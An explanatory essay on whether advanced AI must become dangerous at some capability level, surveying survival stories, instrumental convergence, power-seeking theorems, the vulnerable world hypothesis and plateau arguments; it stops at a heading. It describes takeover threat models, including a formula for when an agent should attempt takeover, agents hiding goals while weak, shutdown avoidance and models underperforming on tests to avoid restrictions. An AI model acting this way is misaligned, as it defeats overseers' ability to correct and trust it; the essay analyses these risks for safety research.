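# Must advanced AI become dangerous at some level of capability, and what would that level depend on?

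## What it would mean for AI to become dangerous at some level

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computer systems for tasks that ordinarily call for human intelligence, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. AI has advanced quickly, and many forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on a simple picture in which capability rises along a line and AI becomes dangerous at some point on it. This picture also shapes policy, as AI companies write plans that commit them to particular safeguards once a system reaches a stated threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

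A dangerous level here means a degree of capability at which catastrophe becomes likely unless something prevents it. The definition leaves open whether AI will ever reach such a level, and whether a threshold is the right way to describe the problem.

### The two-premise argument

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, put the worry in its plainest form. Their first premise is that AI systems will go on improving until they become extremely powerful. Their second is that if AI systems do become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from the two together, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of them. Cappelen and his co-authors describe four ways in which a premise could turn out false, and call them survival stories:

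- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and researchers never learn to build systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. Premise one fails.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. Premise one fails here too, by choice.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals. Premise two fails.
- Oversight: extremely powerful systems exist, and some have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those systems. Premise two fails.

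The stories work as layers of protection, so humanity survives if any one of them holds. For each story, it is useful to ask how likely it is to hold if the earlier ones have failed.

Cappelen and colleagues call AI systems "extremely powerful" if they have the kind of capabilities a system would need to threaten humanity's survival. Because this definition depends on what systems could do rather than on a score, premise one could come true without superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in general ability. They suggest it could instead come true through millions of systems of roughly human ability, in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. Under this definition, a technical plateau would have to rule out both systems that could destroy humanity on their own and systems that a terrorist group could use to do so. It would also have to last for the argument's time frame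 of a few thousand years, so a shortage of training data that held AI back for thirty years would not be enough.

### Three readings of "must"

The statement that AI must become dangerous at some level can mean that research will sooner or later reach a dangerous level. It can also mean that any system at that level is dangerous, whatever its goals and whoever built it. A weaker interpretation is that we should expect danger unless somebody prevents it. People easily confuse these claims and take evidence against one as evidence against them all.

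A permanent worldwide ban on building powerful AI would make the claim about progress false but would not affect the other two. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a cultural plateau, in which humanity declines to build powerful AI, does not imply that such AI is impossible in principle. The banned systems could still have been dangerous if built, and that danger would presumably be the reason for the ban.

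A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every sufficiently powerful AI system would be dangerous. The three philosophers imagine an AI interested only in obscure mathematics, and others that leave the Earth at once and take almost nothing with them. Such systems would be extremely powerful but harmless. These examples don't refute the claim that AI development would produce dangerous systems by default. One such system would show that safe systems are possible without showing that development tends to produce them. On the philosophers' account, the laboratories would simply go back to work and look for systems they could use.

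Denying the default claim means also denying the stronger claim about systems, because if every system at some level is dangerous, then danger is the default at that level. The claim about progress could still be true. Even if ordinary training, with no special care, happened to produce systems that neither harmed people nor helped anyone else to, powerful AI could still arrive on schedule.

These readings do not correspond neatly to the premises. Good oversight would make premise two false, since powerful AI would exist and humanity would survive. But oversight is a form of prevention, so someone who relies on it has more or less granted that danger is the default. If ordinary training produces harmless goals, the default claim is wrong, but if instilling them takes decades of research, alignment is also a form of prevention.

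### Catastrophe and the routes to it

Cappelen and colleagues use "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. Existential risk is a narrower idea. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition Carlsmith discusses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). This would include extinction, but not the deaths of millions if the survivors could rebuild.

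Writers differ on which outcomes to count. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith treats the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, which would seem to include that world too. The choice of outcomes affects the level of capability at which AI would become dangerous. An AI that could help to kill millions might be much less capable than one that could keep humanity from ever recovering. AI might also contribute to an existential catastrophe at levels well below either of these. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022)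 uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without directly being one.

The harm can also arise in different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts these partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do damage that its developer does not want, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are incorrect. In accidents, which the paper calls mistakes, the system does not know that it is doing so. An AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance, and cause a power cut. The paper also includes structural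 risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and which no single change of behaviour would have prevented. Real cases may combine these categories, for instance if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help steal it from its developer.

Greater capability affects the risk from each route differently. For misuse, the system only needs to supply what the user lacks. A system pursuing its own aims has to manage everything else too, including the people who try to stop it. Greater capability can make accidents less likely, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies.

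Preventing one kind of danger from AI does not necessarily prevent the others. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. By AGI, they mean future AI agents of general ability. A system that does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. They argue that alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off between misalignment and misuse, but that many current methods plausibly make misuse more dangerous.

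### How developers make a model

Today's leading systems are built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time in response to the network's errors on examples.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large amount of text and other data, and it learns to predict the next piece. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.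 Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code works.

Data are the examples a model learns from. Compute is the computing power used to make and run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a quantity, like litres, rather than a speed, like litres per minute.

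AI models use compute to produce answers as well as during training. "Reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use much more compute per answer and solve harder problems as a result. Developers also add software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to plan. Products built on the same weights can therefore differ considerably in ability. Training compute is only one of the things that determine what a system can do, and a test score applies only to the set-up in which the model was tested.

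### What a system can do and what it tends to do

An AI system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. Capability is harder to define than it looks, because a test records only what the system did. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and distinguishes having a capability from displaying it. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments showing this gap, in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

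*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) expresses the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. In the usual model of a test, the chance of success rises as ability exceeds difficulty, and extra ability never lowers it. For a propensity, the paper gives each task a lower and an upper bound, and the system does well when its tendency lies between them. For example, a system may be too cautious for some tasks and not cautious enough for others.

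To test the model, they used prompts to push language models to different points, from −3 to +3, on four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions without the knowledge to back them. When systems had similar capabilities, differences in propensity produced predictable differences in performance. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that information about ultracrepidarianism affected the predictions of a program the team had trained to predict success from the demands of each task. This effect appeared on tests where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied. The work shows that behaviour can change a good deal while ability stays roughly the same, but it doesn't show whether an AI would seek power, because the tendencies were mundane and the researchers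 induced them.

According to Bengio and colleagues, for AI systems to permanently escape human control, they would need capabilities that could undermine that control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take.

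### From a level to a region

Capability itself involves several abilities. Those that Bengio and colleagues list for loss of control include planning and acting alone, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and self-replication. They report that experts do not agree on what combination or level of these abilities would be enough.

An invented example shows why the combination of abilities matters. Suppose that AI systems are scored from 0 to 10 on breaking into computers and on carrying out long plans unaided, and that catastrophe becomes likely only when both scores reach 4. System A scores 9 and 2, and System B scores 5 and 5. Only B is dangerous, but A has the higher average (5.5 against 5), so any cut-off on the average that catches B also catches A. On a graph with one ability on each axis, a bent line separates the safe combinations from the dangerous ones. With three abilities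 the border is a surface, and with more it is a higher-dimensional surface that nobody can draw. The danger region is the set of combinations on the dangerous side of the border.

The shape of the border depends on how the harm would come about. In the invented case, each ability is harmless without the other. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that various advanced capabilities could be enough to pose existential risks, without the AI having to be human-level or general. If one such ability were enough by itself, the dangerous region would begin wherever any of them got high enough, and system A might be the dangerous one after all.

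Whether a model is dangerous depends on more than its abilities. It also depends on how many copies are running, what permissions they have and how strong the world's defences are, and a change in any of these can make an unchanged model dangerous. A company that connects its model to cloud servers may bring it closer to that point, while engineers move it further away when they fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

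Progress then looks like a path through this space. If planning improves first, the path may enter the danger region at a different point than if hacking improves first, and some paths may never enter it. If all the abilities always rose together in the same way and the conditions around them stayed the same, there would be only one path, and the point where it entered the region would be a dangerous level in the ordinary sense.

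## The case that sufficiently capable AI is dangerous by default

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into two theses about intelligence and goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used them to argue, with many hedges, that catastrophe might be the default result of building an AI far more intelligent than people. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hedge much less in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

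### The argument step by step

The reasoning these writers share has roughly six steps:

1. Developers will build AI agents that pursue goals, because such agents are useful. (Systems without goals of their own fall outside the argument.)
2. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so making an AI more intelligent does not make its goals good. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they want, or check which goals it has. Some agents will end up with goals that people would not have chosen.
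4. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal, and gains resources and abilities. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. People can switch the agent off or change its goals, and they use resources that it could use. It therefore has a reason to take control away from them.
6. Once the agent is capable enough to succeed, it will act on that reason.

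By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have a lot of this skill and want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom grants that an agent that doesn't see how pointless this is may well lack some kind of wisdom, but he argues that it would still be very good at getting what it wants, which is what matters for predicting its behaviour. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to have complicated goals. The thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals training will produce, so the argument depends heavily on the third step.

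Yudkowsky and Soares defend that step by pointing out that engineers grow an AI through training rather than designing its goals piece by piece. Training selects for good results, and a system can get good results for reasons nobody intended. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the overall argument, describes some standard examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Cappelen and colleagues add a worry that applies even if training works. Companies want AI workers that promote their success, and companies are often in conflict with one another, so an AI with exactly the goals its owner wanted could still work against other people.

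Bostrom's reasoning about survival is typical of arguments for the fourth step. A goal that extends into the future is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still there to work on it, so the agent has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, since a future version with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Bostrom notes exceptions here too, such as an agent that changes its own goals to show possible partners that it will keep a bargain. His list of convergent goals also includes better thinking, better technology and more resources. The goal of acquiring resources leads to the fifth step, which Yudkowsky once summed up by saying that an AI need not hate people to be a danger to them, since it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

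### Where a level of capability comes in

An agent could have a reason to seize control and still never try, because a failed attempt might get it shut down. Suppose that an agent values carrying on under human control at C, a successful takeover at S, and a failed one at F. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth making only when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F) / (S − F).

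If an agent values continued cooperation at 0.5, a successful takeover at 0.9 and a failed one at 0.1 (all invented numbers), attempting a takeover becomes its better option once the chance of success passes 50%. Greater capability raises that chance, so at some level of capability the agent's best plan switches from cooperation to takeover. Bostrom also observes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has.

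An agent can switch abruptly from cooperation to conflict even if its capability rises smoothly and its goals never change. While it would still lose a conflict, it has reason to behave well and to hide its goals from anyone who might correct them, so people who hold this view take little comfort from a good safety record. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that methods that worked on weak systems would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to win.

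By the same formula, the level also depends on how much the agent values human control and on the defences against takeover. If the agent were fairly content under human control, and valued it at 0.85, the attempt would be worthwhile only above a 94% chance of success. If it valued human control more than takeover, no amount of capability would make the attempt worthwhile. Better defences raise the level because they lower the chance of success for an agent of any given ability.

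### A theorem about keeping options open

The instrumental convergence thesis rested on examples and intuition until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave it a mathematical form. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

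For example, suppose a robot starts in a corridor. It can switch itself off for good, or it can enter a workshop with two benches, A and B, and stay at either one. It cannot return to the corridor, and its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. Suppose also that the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to "off", A and B, one to each. In two of the six possible arrangements, "off" gets the 3 and the robot should switch itself off. In the other four, one of the benches gets the 3 and the robot should stay on. If the workshop had ten benches and there were eleven different rewards, switching off would be best in only one-eleventh of the possible arrangements.

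The theorem generalises this by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best choice, exchanging the rewards for "off" and bench A produces a function that makes staying on the best choice. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the extra bench adds functions that favour staying on but have no partner that favours shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the part of the environment with more options as favour the part with fewer, which is what they mean by "most reward functions". In their own example, the agent can stay in three places besides shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later showed that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function then favour avoiding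 shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E means the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot at a bench with a second bench in reach has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

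The proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally, though even very good trained systems rarely act optimally. It also treats shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, and it counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents which care about the long run would gather resources at the expense of others. They also say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower anyone else.

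### The philosophers' replies

Several philosophers have argued that results like these fall well short of showing that catastrophe is the default. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points to a gap in Bostrom's thesis, which is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

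Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later on. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The three biases are weak. They make an option more likely than it would be if every option were equally likely, but not necessarily more likely than not. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

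Thorstad's objection is about how far agents would pursue power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks nobody has established it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more worried about AI than he is, accept a similar point in another paper. A state may seek power without destroying its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

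Thorstad also disputes the step from counting reward functions to predicting behaviour. Suppose we replace the robot's "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, here a sealed room with a hundred benches where the robot does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour going in and never coming out. If we trust the count, we have an easy way to make almost any AI harmless. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those benches much like being switched off, then we can't infer much from the number of states inside Dreamland or outside it.

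His last objection is that the agent might not realistically have ended up with the rearranged values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road and hates the idea of robbing her would want to rob her if the two values were swapped, but it does not follow that this person could easily have become a robber. That depends on how the agent acquired its values, and the theorem's model leaves out training. This objection seems right, and it means that the theorem cannot give the probability that a trained AI will resist shutdown. The theorem can still support the more modest claim that if training fails to produce the intended goals, and the error is not biased towards goals that favour shutdown, the resulting goals will favour staying on more often than shutting down.

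Thorstad doubts that training will miss the intended goals by enough to matter. He asked GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would do, because the orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands morality perfectly but isn't motivated by it.

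Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the thesis is true. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get it. Power is therefore a convergent goal in a precise sense.

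But real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others, and then the ranking can fail to predict what an agent will choose. For example, an agent might have to choose between two kinds of power over three possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first power, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents will choose without further information about their goals.

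This difficulty mostly disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected value, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it usually involves risk and sacrifice.

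The remaining claim is conditional and depends on capability. If an agent maximises expected value, its goals are largely unknown, and it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, then we should expect it to be tempted to seek that power, unless it is already doing very well or would lose a great deal by trying. The first condition depends on how the agent is built and the second on how well its developers control its goals, so neither follows from capability. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be hard, but he says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The case for concern therefore doesn't require every such agent to be tempted.

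### Why safeguards may not keep up

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that oversight, in which people detect and disable dangerous systems, would work for long.

The first is that safety measures depend on what they call fallible bottlenecks. A human supervisor can miss something, and an off switch or an AI lie detector can fail. The second, which they call the perfection barrier, is that safeguards must keep getting more reliable, because small risks add up over time and each increase in capability makes a failure more dangerous and may defeat older safeguards.

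If safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 3% over thirty years and 95% over three thousand. To keep the total below 10% for three thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be under about 1 in 28,000. The argument therefore depends largely on the long period that the three philosophers consider, and also on the risk not shrinking quickly. If the danger were 1% in the first century and halved each century after that, the total would never exceed 2%, however long humanity lasted.

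The third reason is a reply to the hope that more capable AI might bring about such a decline by helping people build better safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to advance unevenly, with periods when no safeguard yet covers a new ability. Enough of these periods would eventually prove fatal, even if safety were ahead most of the time. They also doubt that developers would stop at a safe system. Giving up a little control might bring a lot more power, and a good safety record would encourage developers to do it. This plausibly describes commercial pressure, but it does not show that the dangerous periods will keep coming at a similar level of risk, which the conclusion requires.

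The three philosophers estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each of their four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do not claim that any single story is bound to fail. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of holding gets a 6.25% chance that AI destroys humanity. At 10% for each story the figure is about 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. Moderate optimism about every story is therefore compatible with a serious risk, but the result depends strongly on probabilities that nobody can measure.

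### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A technology with no goals can also be dangerous by default, because people will use it. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is probably the most exact statement of the idea that some level of technology brings disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

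Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and a piece of glass were enough to build one. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because they could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stay silent without explaining why. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later somebody would have used the method, and others would have followed.

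The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, a threshold much lower than extinction.

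The condition at the end is essential. Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

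The level therefore depends on both the technology and the world it enters. Bostrom says the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

One objection is that the ability to coordinate may improve along with technology. Suppose that the means of destruction and the capacity to control them both grow, and that disaster becomes likely only when destructive power gets well ahead of control. If control keeps pace, technology never reaches the dangerous level. If control lags at first and then catches up, the danger is temporary, and further progress eventually reduces the risk. In the simplest case, humanity could agree not to build powerful AI and enforce the agreement, and the risk from AI would stay at zero however advanced other technologies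 became.

This objection refutes the claim that a dangerous level must exist, but not Bostrom's hypothesis, which applies only while civilisation remains in the semi-anarchic default condition. A world that coordinates well enough has left that condition. Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that civilisation could remain there and still never reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, perhaps because defences always kept up.

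In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rival to Bostrom's view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. The two hypotheses could both be true, because Nielsen's concerns extinction while Bostrom's concerns devastation. For example, an invention might kill a quarter of the population and humanity might then recover.

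Nielsen does not claim to know which kind of world we live in. He once thought that whether very simple and very destructive technologies exist depended only on the laws of physics and on what people had already invented, but he now thinks it also depends on accidents of history. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can fight off. He also argues that coordination may not improve by itself, because much of safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and markets supply too little of such goods.

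## The case that progress may stop below a dangerous level

An AI that never becomes capable enough cannot cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals and whoever uses it. No law of nature requires AI to pass every level of capability. Growth usually runs into limits eventually, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a type of aircraft engine reaches its top speed. AI progress depends on chips, energy, training data and good ideas, and any of these could run short. If that happened early enough, the result would be the technical plateau that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list first among their survival stories.

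Hardly anyone denies that AI capability has a limit, but people disagree about how high it is. A limit far above human ability would not protect anyone, so someone who relies on a plateau for safety has to argue that the limit is low and that no later invention will raise it.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed the worry that we may be unable to rank minds by intelligence. As Cappelen and colleagues explain it, intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language use and creativity, and these may not combine into one quantity that a system can have more or less of. If they don't, machines might beat people at one well-defined task after another without becoming more intelligent overall.

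This is a good objection to forecasts that treat intelligence as a single number. It is less reassuring about danger, because a system that surpassed people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers would be no safer if those abilities couldn't be combined into one score. Cappelen and colleagues also mention Bostrom's point that speed gives superintelligence at least one clear meaning. A machine that had the same thoughts as a person, but a trillion times faster, would do more than 30,000 years of human thinking every second.

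### Problems that resist thought

An AI could be extremely intelligent and still fail, because some problems can't be solved by thinking. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

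Other problems require a search through combinations. If a computer has to try every setting of a row of on-off switches, each extra switch doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about twenty more switches in the same time. Clever methods sometimes avoid the search, but for many problems nobody knows of such a method. Some questions also need an experiment, and a researcher who wants to know what a drug does to people over five years may have to wait five years to find out.

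*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five areas: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

How discouraging this is depends on the scale used to measure progress. In the Elo system used for chess ratings, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. Steady gains in rating therefore multiply a player's advantage over a fixed opponent. An AI in conflict with people would also need only to outperform them, and people face the same chaos and wait for the same experiments. These limits would matter more for a plan that relied on new science, since the experiments would take time and might reveal the plan.

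### Diminishing returns to research

Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Thorstad argues against a strong version of this idea, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

His main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more money and labour into research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

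Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better AI might design a chip in an afternoon, but somebody still has to mine the materials and build the factory.

Chalmers defends the feedback loop by arguing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing differed only modestly from an average person in design ability, yet Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

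Diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling. Suppose that an AI improves its own ability by 10% in the first round, and that each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before. The total gain will never exceed about 21%. Now suppose instead that the percentage gain in each round is 10% divided by the round number, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on. Returns still diminish, but ability grows without limit. It takes more than 600 rounds to double, though that could still happen quickly if the rounds are short. Showing that progress will plateau therefore requires knowing how quickly returns diminish.

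Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made this point in a discussion of Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. He argued that standard economic models predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He regards them as one of several reasons to demand a strong argument for the singularity hypothesis, and he thinks nobody has supplied one. Harris added that an AI able to do most jobs might still be unable to overpower humanity.

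Thorstad seems right that a few years of fast growth are not enough evidence for an intelligence explosion. But his argument is mainly about growth over many orders of magnitude. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore supports a plateau below the dangerous level only if that level is far above human ability.

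### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

If AI were approaching a ceiling, measurements might show its progress slowing. Much of the debate uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. GPT-4, a 2023 model, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

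To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI model several times each and fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The numbers α and β describe the model, and the horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. For example, suppose that a model has a two-hour horizon and that its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It would then succeed on a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks, and on 80% of half-hour tasks.

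A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the model can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work. The human times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project well.

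METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That rate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

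Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But in *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues more generally that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of capability, as degrees do for temperature. An exponential rise in the time horizon could therefore reflect a steady or even slowing rise in capability.

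### Exponential or S-shaped?

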